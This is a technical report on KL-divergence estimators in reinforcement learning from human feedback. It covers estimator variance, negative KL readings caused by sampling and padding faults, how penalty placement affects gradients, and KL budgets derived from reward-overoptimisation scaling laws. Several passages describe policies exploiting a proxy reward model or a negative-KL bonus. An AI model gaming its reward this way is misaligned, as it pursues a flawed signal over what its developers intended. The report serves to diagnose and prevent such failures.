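The exact estimator had the smallest standard deviation, and k1 would need roughly twice as many responses to match its precision. The number of responses needed scales with the variance, so k3, whose standard deviation was 16 times that of k1, would need about 250 times as many responses as k1 for the same precision. Tuning λ removed this excess variance but gave no improvement over k1, so the control variate did not help on this task even at its best setting.

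The standard deviations look small because each estimate averages over 512 prompts. If the prompts contribute independently, the k1 value for a single response has a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats, more than half the KL being measured.

The spread of k3 differed greatly between prompts and was largest for neutral and negative ones, where the policy occasionally wrote a negative review that had been likely under the reference. This is the same effect as the single-token spike, but over a whole review. For some prompts the variance of r may be infinite, so more samples would not reliably settle the estimate.

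k3 is unbiased in theory, so its mean of 6.28 is unexpected. Amini and colleagues attribute the gap to numerical instability in computing r, but a shortage of rare samples could also have contributed. When r is close to zero, as it is for most responses at this KL, k3 is almost exactly k1 − 1. The average recovers the missing nat only through rare responses with a very large r, and a finite sample can easily contain too few of them.

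These numbers do not apply directly to a GRPO log. GRPO trainers apply k3 to each token and then average, whereas this experiment applied it once to the ratio for the whole response. By the chain rule, this choice makes no difference for k1. For k3, the two methods give different values for the same response, although their averages agree. Per-token ratios are much closer to 1, so per-token k3 should be far steadier than 2.54 suggests, though it should still spike occasionally, as described above.

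Amini and colleagues also tested whether the estimator affects training. They trained policies by reinforcement learning, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, and estimated the gradient of the KL penalty either from k1 or from the exact per-token sum. They ran each setting five times. Both the reward and the final KL varied considerably between runs with k1, while all five runs with the exact sum reached a high reward at a moderate KL.

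They then trained 18 models with each estimator, using values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and identified the models on the frontier of reward against KL. A model is on the frontier if no other model matches or beats it on both reward and KL. Models trained with the exact estimator made up 76 per cent of the frontier, and 95 per cent of the part below 5 nats. Both shares were statistically significant.

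This is good evidence that a noisy KL estimate can make training less consistent, at least for a small model on an easy task. It is weaker evidence about quality, because the reward on the frontier is the proxy the runs were optimising. The repeated runs are probably the more useful result for anyone using KL as an alarm. Identical settings produced quite different KL values with a k1 penalty, so some runs could cross a fixed limit while others stayed below it.

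### How the estimator changes an alarm

Suppose a team stops a run when its estimate of sequence KL exceeds 10 nats, the true value is steady at 8, and each check averages 16 responses. If k1 has a standard deviation of 4 nats per response, similar to the figure implied by the GPT-2 experiment, the average has a standard deviation of 1 nat. With roughly normal errors, a single check then has about a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, and 50 independent checks have a 68 per cent chance of at least one. The exact per-token estimator would reduce that 68 per cent to about 9 per cent if it cuts the noise as much as it did for GPT-2. Averaging the last ten k1 readings would also remove nearly all the false alarms, but the team would take longer to notice a real rise.

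With k3 on whole responses, the same team would usually see a value of about 7, because most responses would lack the 1 nat that rare samples supply. The alarm threshold would then effectively be 11 nats, except when a single rare response triggered the alarm by itself. k2 on whole responses would be useless because its mean is at least half of KL squared, which is 32 nats when KL is 8, so the alarm would go off immediately and stay on.

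k3 is better suited to per-token alarms at very low KL. Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters*, a guide for users of the company's training service, says that in the company's experience training has been stable when KL is below 0.01. It treats values above the recommended threshold as a sign of numerical instability or another possible problem. This KL compares the policy that generated the data with the policy being updated, so it doesn't measure drift from the reference, but it is a real example of a near-zero threshold. If the log-ratios behave like those in Schulman's test, an average of k1 over 1,000 tokens at a true KL of 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.0045, so a healthy run at 0.006 could easily appear to be over the limit. With k3 the standard error is about 0.00045. The service logs two of Schulman's estimators, which is sensible because a large disagreement between them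 can mean the estimate is unreliable.

The same comparison can check a spike in KL from the reference. If k3 jumps and k1 on the same tokens barely moves, a few extreme ratios are the likely cause, and a list of the tokens with the largest k3 will show them. If both rise and stay high, the policy has probably moved. The exact per-token sum on the stored responses is a better check than either, since it doesn't depend on which token the policy sampled at each position. Raising the threshold until k3 stops triggering it is a poor substitute, because k3 tends to underestimate KL between spikes and the higher threshold would miss more real increases.

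These estimates assume that the tokens were sampled from the policy whose probabilities go into the formula. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, if the tokens come from any other source, the result is still non-negative but no longer estimates KL in either direction. A k3 curve can therefore look normal when the sampling is wrong, while k1 may turn negative and reveal the fault.

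## Why a KL reading can be negative

KL itself is never negative. If r is the reference probability divided by the policy probability, KL is the average of −log r under the policy. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log r is at most the log of the average of r. The average of r is at most 1, so its log is at most zero, and KL is therefore at least zero. A reading of −3 nats means that the measurement doesn't match the definition. The cause can be ordinary noise or a fault that rewards the policy for moving away from the reference.

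The plain log-ratio, k1, is usually the estimator from the last section that goes negative, so a team that logs only one of the others won't get a negative reading as a warning.

### Noise in a small batch

Amini and colleagues point out that an average of k1 can fall below zero by chance. In Schulman's test at a true KL of 0.005, k1 had a standard deviation of 0.1, so an average over 64 samples has a standard error of 0.0125 and is negative about 34 per cent of the time. With 1,000 samples the chance falls to 6 per cent, and with 10,000 it is almost zero.

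For the normal distributions in that test, the expected average of n values of k1 is √(n × KL / 2) standard errors above zero. Language models seem to behave similarly, at least in the GPT-2 experiment, where a KL of 6.76 nats implies a standard deviation of 3.7 nats per response and the results suggested about 3.6. By this rule, a batch of 64 responses has a 4 per cent chance of a negative reading when the sequence KL is 0.1 nats, and a negligible chance when it is 1 nat. Noise is therefore a good explanation for a negative reading in the first few steps, when the policy has barely moved, but a poor one later.

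### Tokens that do not come from the policy

When the sampled tokens come from a distribution μ, the average of k1 is

E_μ[log (π / π_ref)] = KL(μ ‖ π_ref) − KL(μ ‖ π)

The second term is zero when μ is the policy. Otherwise, the reading is negative whenever the sampler is closer to the reference than to the policy, as measured by these two KLs. A larger batch doesn't correct this, because the average converges to the same negative number.

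Old samples are the simplest cause of a negative reading. The first batch of a run comes from a policy identical to the reference, so the first term is zero. After one update, the average of k1 on those same responses is the negative of the forward KL. This is harmless if fresh responses arrive soon, but some systems let the sampler run many updates behind the trainer. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models for 40 steps while the sampler kept its initial weights. In such a set-up, k1 measured from the initial model would stay negative however far the policy moved. The lag also hurt training. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, an uncorrected run ended with 0.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 46.5 per cent with up-to-date samples.

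*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects for older samples by reweighting each token's k3, and Hugging Face's GRPO trainer offers the same correction as an option.

Sampling settings can cause the same problem even when the weights are up to date. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each position, and top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose that at every position the policy gives the kept tokens a total probability of 0.80 and the reference gives them 0.95, with both dividing it among those tokens in the same proportions. Each sampled token then contributes log(0.80/0.95), or about −0.17 nats, and the total for a 200-token response is about −34 nats. The policy has moved probability to unlikely tokens, but the sampler never picks them, so their positive log-ratios are missing from the estimate.

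A temperature mismatch can make the reading too low or too high. Suppose a position has two possible tokens, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 while the reference gives them 0.85 and 0.15. The true KL is 0.009 nats. If the engine samples at a temperature of 0.7 while the trainer computes probabilities at 1, k1 averages −0.018. With the two models swapped, the true KL is 0.008 and the reading is 0.034, about four times the true value. So the error turns the reading negative when training has made the policy less certain, and inflates it when training has made it more certain. Huang and colleagues may have seen the second effect when they reproduced OpenAI's 2019 code. In an informal test without the temperature correction, KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

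These mismatches are not rare. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, surveyed training frameworks, technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed their training sampler, seven used truncation or a mismatched temperature without correcting for it. Some mismatches came from framework defaults or generation settings inherited with the model, so an engineer may not know about them.

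### The minimum-length case

A minimum response length can cause much larger errors. The generation code enforces it by blocking the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. Suppose that at each of the first 20 positions, the policy gives end-of-text a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.1, while the relative probabilities of the other tokens are the same under both. Each of those other tokens is then nine times less likely under the policy than under the reference. Because the sampler has to choose one of them, the k1 value at each position is log(1/9), or −2.2 nats.

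| Measurement | Nats per forced token | Nats over 20 tokens | Change in reward at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −2.20 | −43.9 | +2.20 |
| k3 | 5.80 | 116 | −5.80 |
| Exact per-token estimator | 1.76 | 35.2 | −1.76 |
| k1, with end-of-text forbidden in both models' probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because the two models assign identical probabilities once neither can end the response. With no minimum length and the same probabilities at every position, the true sequence KL would be only 1.95 nats, since most responses would end immediately. If the policy has also changed the relative probabilities of the other tokens, k1 rises by the KL between the two models' distributions over those tokens, but it stays negative until that KL exceeds 2.2 nats per token.

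The penalty has become a bonus of 2.2. Huang and colleagues used the same β of 0.05 in their summarisation runs, and the reward model gave one of their example summaries a score of 4.5, about twice the bonus. The bonus has no upper limit. Raising the policy's end-of-text probability to 0.999 increases it to 6.8, even if the first 20 tokens stay the same.

Hugging Face's FAQ warns that exploiting a bug like this can be much easier than learning the real reward, though it reports no experiment. One edition gets the minimum-length case backwards. It says the policy gives end-of-text a very low probability, which would make the other tokens more likely and the reading positive. The version quoted in the forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* gets the direction right.

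How easily training can end up exploiting the loophole depends on the algorithm. PPO treats the penalty as a constant when it computes an update, so it does not directly optimize for a higher end-of-text probability. That probability can still rise, because when forced tokens earn less reward than expected, the update lowers their probability and end-of-text gains some of it. The reverse happens when they earn more, but Wang and colleagues show for truncated samplers that the two effects need not cancel, for instance because long responses fail more often and contribute more tokens. If k1 is part of the loss instead, the update can follow its gradient directly toward a higher end-of-text probability.

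A negative k1 increases a single response's reward, but with correct sampling the policy cannot gain from this on average, because the expected penalty is β times the true KL, which is never negative. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on diffusion language models, still cites the risk of rewarding "negative divergences" as a reason to use k2 rather than k1.

Changing the estimator removes the bonus but does not fix the sampling fault. In the example, k3 gives 116 nats. This value is no longer an estimate of KL, a problem noted in PyTorch's documentation, but an engineer would probably conclude that the policy had moved very far, and increase β. The run would also receive a penalty of 5.8 for text that the sampler forced it to write.

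### Padding and end-of-text errors

Responses in a batch differ in length, so the code fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. In the OpenAI summarisation code that Huang and colleagues reconstructed, the sampler apparently always generates 48 tokens, and a later step replaces everything after the end-of-text token with padding. The policy did not choose those padding tokens, so their average log-ratio can be negative. If 100 of them stay in the sum and each has a log-probability 0.5 nats lower under the policy than under the reference, they add −50 nats to the reading.

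The opposite mistake is to mask too many tokens. Many models have no padding token, and Huang and colleagues describe the common practice of padding with the end-of-text token. A mask that drops every padding token then also drops the real end-of-text token. With the probabilities from the minimum-length example and correct sampling, the policy would end the response nine times out of ten, and each ending would contribute +2.2 nats. Without those contributions, the position averages −0.22 nats instead of 1.76.

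### Different probabilities in the generator and the trainer

Most large runs use one program, such as vLLM, to write responses and another to compute the updates. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, because they round numbers differently and add them in a different order. The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks the model uses.

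*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) measured this by generating responses with one program and scoring them with the other. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the mismatch in a response's log-probability grew with the length of the response. FP16, a more precise format, made the mismatch about 24 times smaller.

The average can be small even when the sampler and trainer assign very different probabilities to a few tokens. In *LongCat-Next* (2026), some tokens had a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and about 0.01 in the trainer, while the other tokens in the same response typically differed by about 0.001. The developers found that a single such token often triggered a collapse.

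Measured KL depends on which program computes the policy's probabilities and which computes the reference's. Before the first update, the reading is zero if the trainer computes both, even if the trainer and generator disagree. If the trainer computes the policy's probabilities and the generator computes the reference's, the reading at that point averages minus the KL between generator and trainer. A discrepancy of 0.001 nats per token would then give −5 nats for a 5,000-token response. Swapping the two programs' roles would give +5 nats.

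A mismatch between the probabilities computed by the trainer and the generation engine can ruin a run even when KL looks normal. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared ordinary vLLM generation with an engine built to match the trainer's probabilities exactly. The comparison is strong evidence because the paired runs differed only in the engine. For a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, validation reward in the vLLM run fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280, while the matched run reached 0.534. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, but the k1 and k3 estimates of KL hardly moved. Those estimates measured KL from the previous policy rather than the reference, and positive and negative k1 terms partly cancelled.

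### Telling noise from a fault

The easiest check is to measure the KL before training starts, when the policy and the reference are identical and it should be zero apart from rounding error. If it isn't, the two models are probably receiving different inputs or running with different settings. One possible cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If dropout is active only when the trainer scores the policy, k1 will tend to be negative from the first step. OpenAI's 2019 code disabled dropout.

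If the reading turns negative later, chance is the first explanation to rule out. The spread of k1 between responses gives the standard error, and ten times as many fresh responses cut that error to about a third. If the negative reading was due to noise, it should then move above zero or very close to it, whereas a fault would leave it where it was. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for ten negative readings in a row from separate batches, since the probability is below 1 in 1,000 if the errors are roughly symmetric.

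A more sensitive check is to compare k1 with the exact per-token estimator on the same tokens. If each token is sampled from the policy, the expected difference between the two is zero at every prefix. In the temperature example, the mean difference is −0.027 nats. Over 32,000 such tokens the standard error is about 0.0006, so a single batch would show the fault clearly. The exact estimator alone would not reveal it, because its value is positive with or without the fault.

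An engineer can test for the cause by generating a batch with pure sampling. Hugging Face recommends no minimum length, no top-k limit and a top-p of 1.0, and the temperature must match the trainer's. If the negative reading disappears, the sampling settings caused it. Otherwise, the remaining possible causes are stale weights, numerical differences and padding errors.

Recomputing log-probabilities can separate the effect of numerical differences from that of stale weights. verl logs `rollout_corr/kl`, which *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) defines as the average over sampled tokens of the generator's log-probability minus the trainer's. Li and colleagues add a third value, the trainer's log-probability at the weights the generator used. This value differs from the generator's because of numerical differences, and from the trainer's current value because of stale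 weights.

This check can miss the distortion that top-k or top-p sampling causes in the KL. Wang and colleagues note that vLLM by default returns the probabilities from before truncation, so the generator's and trainer's probabilities can still match exactly on every token.

A team can compare the two programs without sampling noise by computing over the whole vocabulary, as *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does with stored model outputs. The numerical part of the difference can be brought to zero. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports a persistent nonzero KL between vLLM and the trainer in an ordinary BF16 run, and exactly zero after the researchers made both use the same arithmetic.

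When truncation is deliberate, the trainer can apply it too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* stores the set of tokens the sampler could choose from and restricts the policy to the same set during training. If the policy's probabilities are rescaled over that set, k1 estimates the KL from the truncated policy to the reference, which cannot be negative.

### When a negative reading invalidates the run

If the average KL estimate stays several standard errors below zero across fresh batches, the KL curve is invalid, and so is any KL budget or alarm based on it. Whether the run is also invalid depends mainly on how it uses the estimate.

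If the run subtracts k1 from the reward, it has been optimising the wrong objective. The team should fix the fault and restart from a checkpoint saved before it took effect. That checkpoint may be earlier than the first negative reading, because real policy movement elsewhere can hide the error. An exception is reasonable when the bonus is tiny. At β = 0.05, a reading of −0.5 nats adds 0.025 to the reward, which matters little when scores for the same prompt differ by whole points.

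If KL is only a diagnostic, the policy may be fine, and the team can measure KL again on new responses from the saved checkpoints. The team still needs to evaluate the model, because a sampling fault can damage training even without a KL penalty. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues with no KL penalty, truncated sampling lowered a 9-billion-parameter model's held-out accuracy from 78.7 to 75.3 per cent in ten steps. When the trainer applied the same truncation, accuracy rose to 84.2 per cent.

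TRL's PPO code has printed a warning that negative KL "might be a precursor for failed training". In the forum thread *Unstable PPO training*, a user who got this warning reported a KL of −5,529.82. The average ratio between the policy's new and old token probabilities, which should be near 1, was about 2 × 10^15, and the run then crashed with invalid numbers. Chance cannot plausibly produce values like these. No one in the thread identified the cause, but one fix the user tried, setting a minimum output length, can itself make KL negative.

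## How the KL term itself can make a run fail

A run with a KL penalty logs its KL estimate and also uses it to update the model. The penalty pushes the parameters against the estimate's gradient, which is the direction that increases the estimate fastest. k1 and k3 are both unbiased estimates of KL, but this doesn't guarantee that their gradients are correct.

Whether the gradient is right depends on where the code puts the KL estimate. PPO code usually subtracts it from the reward as a constant. GRPO code usually adds it to the loss and differentiates it.

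### The two parts of the gradient

If k is an unbiased estimator, KL is the sum over responses of π(y) × k(y). Changing the parameters changes both factors, so the product rule gives two parts:

∇KL = Σ_y π(y) ∇k(y) + Σ_y k(y) ∇π(y) = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

The path-wise part, E[∇k], is how the formula's value changes for responses already sampled, and the score-function part, E[k ∇log π], is how the policy's probability of sampling each response changes. An estimate in the loss supplies only the path-wise part, because the software treats the sampled responses as fixed. An estimate in the reward supplies only the score-function part, because a policy-gradient update multiplies each response's reward by ∇log π. Either placement is therefore correct only if the part it leaves out is zero.

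For k1, the path-wise part of the gradient is zero. The reference has no trainable parameters, so ∇k1 is ∇log π. Its average is Σ_y ∇π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the whole KL gradient. In the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so it only adds noise to training.

For k3, neither part is zero. With r again the reference probability divided by the policy probability, ∇k3 is (1 − r)∇log π. Its average under the policy is −Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇log π(y), which is the gradient of the forward KL. Putting k3 in the loss therefore pulls the policy towards the reference, but it minimizes the forward KL instead of the reverse KL in the RLHF objective. Putting k3 in the reward gives the other part of the gradient, which is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient.

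*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives these results for the loss. It also points out that k2, although a biased estimate of KL, gives the correct gradient in expectation when used in the loss, because its gradient is k1 × ∇log π.

The two-token example used earlier to compare the estimators shows the size of these effects. The reference gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the only trainable parameter is the log odds of A. A positive gradient then means the penalty lowers A's probability back towards 0.5.

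| Placement | Gradient if A is sampled | Gradient if B is sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.059 | 1.448 | 0.198 (correct) |
| k2 in the loss | 0.059 | 1.448 | 0.198 (correct) |
| k1 in the loss | 0.100 | −0.900 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.044 | 3.600 | 0.400 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.014 | −2.152 | −0.202 |

In this example, k3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference. B has become too rare, so its k3 is large and the policy receives a large penalty for sampling it. The penalty makes B rarer, which raises its k3 further. k1 is negative for B, so it acts as a bonus that makes B more common again. The two k3 rows add up to 0.198, and Shah and colleagues note that using the same estimator in both places recovers the correct gradient.

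### Large gradients and missing future terms

When the policy is close to the reference, r is close to 1 and 1 − r is almost the same as −log r, so k3 in the loss behaves much like the correct penalty. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, describe what happens when the policy is further from the reference. For a response that is 1,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference, the correct multiplier on ∇log π is 6.9, but k3 in the loss gives 0.999 and can never exceed 1. For a token with probability 0.5 under the reference and 0.0001 under the policy, the correct multiplier is −8.5, but k3 in the loss gives −4,999. The single-token spikes described earlier therefore also produce huge updates when k3 is in the loss.

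DeepSeek changed its penalty for this reason, according to *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a set of notes on that model's technical report. As mentioned earlier, the new penalty multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. With fresh samples this ratio equals 1, but its gradient is ∇log π, which restores the missing score-function part. The total gradient becomes (k3 + 1 − r)∇log π, which simplifies to k1 × ∇log π. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights each version of the penalty needs for older samples. Zhang and Ba prove that their top-token estimator gives the right value and gradient at each position.

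A correct gradient at each token can still be incomplete for the whole response, because an early token affects which prefixes come later. In the earlier example where responses start with "Yes" or "No", choosing "No" adds 2 nats of KL at the next position. A penalty in the loss that treats each token separately doesn't count those 2 nats against "No", so its gradient at the first token is 31 per cent too small.

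### How much the gradient error matters

Tang and Munos first tested the placements on a toy problem with 100 possible responses. They started the policy away from the reference and trained it on the KL term alone. With k1 in the loss, KL rose, probably because the updates were a random walk. With k3 in the loss, KL fell, but more slowly than with the correct gradient. When they added a reward, k3 in the loss converged to a different policy from the one the RLHF objective defines.

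Their experiments with language models had mixed results. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH problems and plotted reward against KL. Using k3 in the loss produced a curve similar to that of the correct gradient, which Tang and Munos attribute to the low KL in these runs. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter reference model, so that KL was high from the start. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress. Gradients that also counted the effect on later tokens reduced KL fastest.

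Shah and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 MATH problems with fresh samples and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They tested the models on two sets of math problems (in domain) and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions (out of domain).

| Placement | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
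| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable, but lower final scores |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Full or partial collapse at every β |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1. This fits the theory, since β multiplies the noise from the KL term, which doesn't pull the policy toward the reference on average. Increasing β in response to rising KL in such a run would make the problem worse.

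Of the two stable placements, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with k1 in the reward were on average 19.06 per cent higher out of domain and 6.21 per cent higher in domain, in relative terms. For Llama, the relative gains were 3.65 per cent out of domain and 15.94 per cent in domain.

The collapses are strong evidence that the KL term alone can ruin a run, because only the penalty changed while the model, data and reward stayed the same. The runs used verifiable rewards, so the policy had no learned reward model to exploit. This also limits what we can learn from them about ordinary RLHF, where a badly placed penalty and a flawed reward model could interact.

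The gap between the two stable placements is harder to interpret. The same β restrains the policy by different amounts in each, and raising β lowered scores in these runs, so some of the gap could come from a difference in effective strength. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing reward at equal KL, and found little difference. But Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen with k3 in both the reward and the loss, at β = 0.1, and it beat k3 in the loss alone on every evaluation. That suggests the gap comes from the gradient, although they could not explain it from the forward KL or the entropy (how varied the outputs are) of the trained policies.

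They also tested asynchronous training, in which the responses come from an older version of the policy and none of the four placements has an exactly correct gradient. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level means older samples, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. Runs with no KL term were unstable. Adding k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss made training stable, but the other two placements did not.

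### A negative reading caused by the penalty

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* describes a run in which misplacing k1 in the loss also corrupted the KL curve. The researchers trained a diffusion language model on Sudoku with each estimator in the loss. With k1, reward rose at first, then fluctuated wildly and fell to zero about midway through training. Meanwhile, the KL estimate dropped sharply below zero and the gradients grew uncontrollably.

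The paper's explanation is that k1 in the loss did nothing to restrain the policy. The experiments made eight updates per batch, and reusing samples this way probably made the problem worse, because the gradient of k1 averages to zero only on fresh samples. On a stored batch, the loss contains log π − log π_ref for a fixed set of responses, and training can lower this term without limit by making those responses less likely. The optimiser then pushes the KL reading below zero, even if the sampling settings are right.

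k3 failed differently, with rare but extreme spikes in both the estimate and the gradient, and the model learned little. k2 trained smoothly and reached the highest reward. The k3 spikes come from the whole-response exponential described earlier, so ordinary language models with token-level k3 should suffer less. Even for diffusion models the result may not be general, as *MDPO* reports only small differences between k2 and k3 in preliminary experiments.

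### When k1 in the reward also fails

k1 in the reward is correct for an algorithm that uses rewards as they are, but GRPO rescales them. It subtracts the average score of the responses to the same prompt and divides by their standard deviation. Yao and colleagues show that a KL penalty added before this step changes the objective. In their experiments it made all three Qwen3 models collapse, from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters.

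A group of four correct answers shows how the objective can change. All four score 1, so without a penalty their advantages (the weights on each response's update) would be zero. Suppose their k1 totals are 5, 6, 7 and 8 nats and β is 0.01. The penalties differ by at most 0.03, but dividing by their standard deviation produces advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These are as large as the advantages in a group with both right and wrong answers. A β of 0.001 gives the same advantages, so β has no effect in such groups.

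Shah and colleagues may have found the same placement stable because their main runs did not divide by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues instead calculate the advantage from the original scores, then subtract β times the sum of the log-ratios over the current token and all later ones. With this method, their 30-billion-parameter model solved 63.9 per cent of AIME24, a set of competition problems, within 16 attempts, compared with 51.3 per cent with KL in the loss. Their 4-billion-parameter model did worse with the new method, solving 41.1 per cent compared with 46.5 per cent.

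### The same β can mean different objectives

To know which objective a run optimised, a reader needs the KL estimator and where the penalty was applied, as well as β. For example, Huang and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their summarisation runs and subtracted the penalty from the reward. Lambert notes that open-instruct, an open training codebase, also uses 0.05 but applies the penalty directly in the loss.

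The three-response example from the start of the report shows how far apart the results can be. The reward is 1.2 for response C and zero for the other two, and the reference gives C a probability of 0.10. If training follows the average gradient until it settles, it ends here:

| Placement | Probability of C, β = 0.5 | KL, β = 0.5 | Probability of C, β = 0.25 | KL, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
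| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.90 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 1.43 |
| k1 in the loss, or k3 in the reward | 1.00 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 2.30 |

At β = 0.5, k3 in the loss allows more KL than the correct penalty does, but at β = 0.25 it allows less, so there is no fixed conversion between the two. In the bottom row, the policy ends up where it would with no penalty.

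A KL blow-up may therefore come from the penalty's implementation, and a team should rule that out before it blames the reward model or the data. One check is to repeat a short run with a larger β, which should lower the final KL if the penalty works. Another is to take a checkpoint that has moved away from the reference, train it on the KL term alone, and measure KL on fresh samples. KL should fall if the penalty works, but it should not fall reliably with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. k3 in the loss would usually pass this test, because the forward and reverse KL have the same minimum when there is no reward, so the team also has to read the code or the configuration file.

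## KL budgets and the point where quality peaks

A KL budget is a limit, set before training, on how far the policy may move from the reference policy. The best argument for setting one is that, with a fixed reward model and training method, gold reward rises and then falls smoothly as KL increases, peaking at a predictable KL. An engineer who knew where the peak was could stop training near the best checkpoint without collecting human ratings during the run.

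### The founding experiment

Tracing the curve requires many quality measurements per run, which is expensive with human raters. Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

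They optimised with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n involves no training. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

If d is the square root of KL, these formulas describe the gain in gold reward over the reference policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

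The researchers fitted the coefficients α and β to their measurements. Roughly, α describes how fast optimisation improves quality and β how fast that benefit diminishes. This β is not the penalty coefficient, which was zero in nearly all their runs.

The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula. The researchers chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10 nats, and the new results followed the curve. They chose the reinforcement learning formula by trying several and keeping the one that fitted and extrapolated best. That formula also cannot be right very close to zero KL, where its slope is infinite.

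Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the proxy's errors on text unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping. In their simplest model of a noisy proxy, random noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward but never makes it fall.

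### Where the peak falls

The peak is where the slope of R is zero:

best-of-n: α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β)

reinforcement learning: α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

Squaring d gives the KL at the peak. The gain there is α²/(4β) for best-of-n and β × exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. (One chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum best-of-n score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

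Suppose a reinforcement learning run has α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, values made up for illustration. The gold score peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.39, which is a KL of d² ≈ 54.6 nats. The gain at that point is 1.48 standard deviations of the gold score.

| KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward | Share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.17 | 79% |
| 27.3 (half the peak KL) | 5.22 | 1.41 | 95% |
| 54.6 (peak) | 7.39 | 1.48 | 100% |
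| 109 (twice the peak KL) | 10.4 | 1.37 | 92% |
| 218 (four times) | 14.8 | 0.91 | 61% |
| 403 (7.4 times) | 20.1 | 0 | 0% |

The curve is broad near its peak, so a KL budget only has to be roughly right. If u is d divided by its value at the peak, the policy achieves a fraction u(1 − log u) of the peak gain, whatever α and β are. Stopping at half the ideal KL therefore loses about 5 per cent of the gain, and stopping at twice the ideal KL loses about 8 per cent.

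Crossing the budget is also less serious than a failed run. Past the peak, responses are worse than the best checkpoint's, but by this formula they remain better than the reference policy's until KL reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. A team that has saved its checkpoints can go back to the best one.

### What moves the peak

The location of the peak depends heavily on the size of the reward model. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because β is inside an exponential, modest changes in it move the peak a long way. In the example, lowering β by 10 per cent moves the peak from 55 to 106 nats, and raising it by 10 per cent moves the peak to 32. A budget of 55 nats would still capture about 95 per cent of the available gain in both cases, because the curve is broad near its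 peak. But if β were 0.3, the peak would be at 7 nats, and a policy at 55 nats would be no better than the reference.

More preference data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, although the coefficients changed too irregularly to fit a formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

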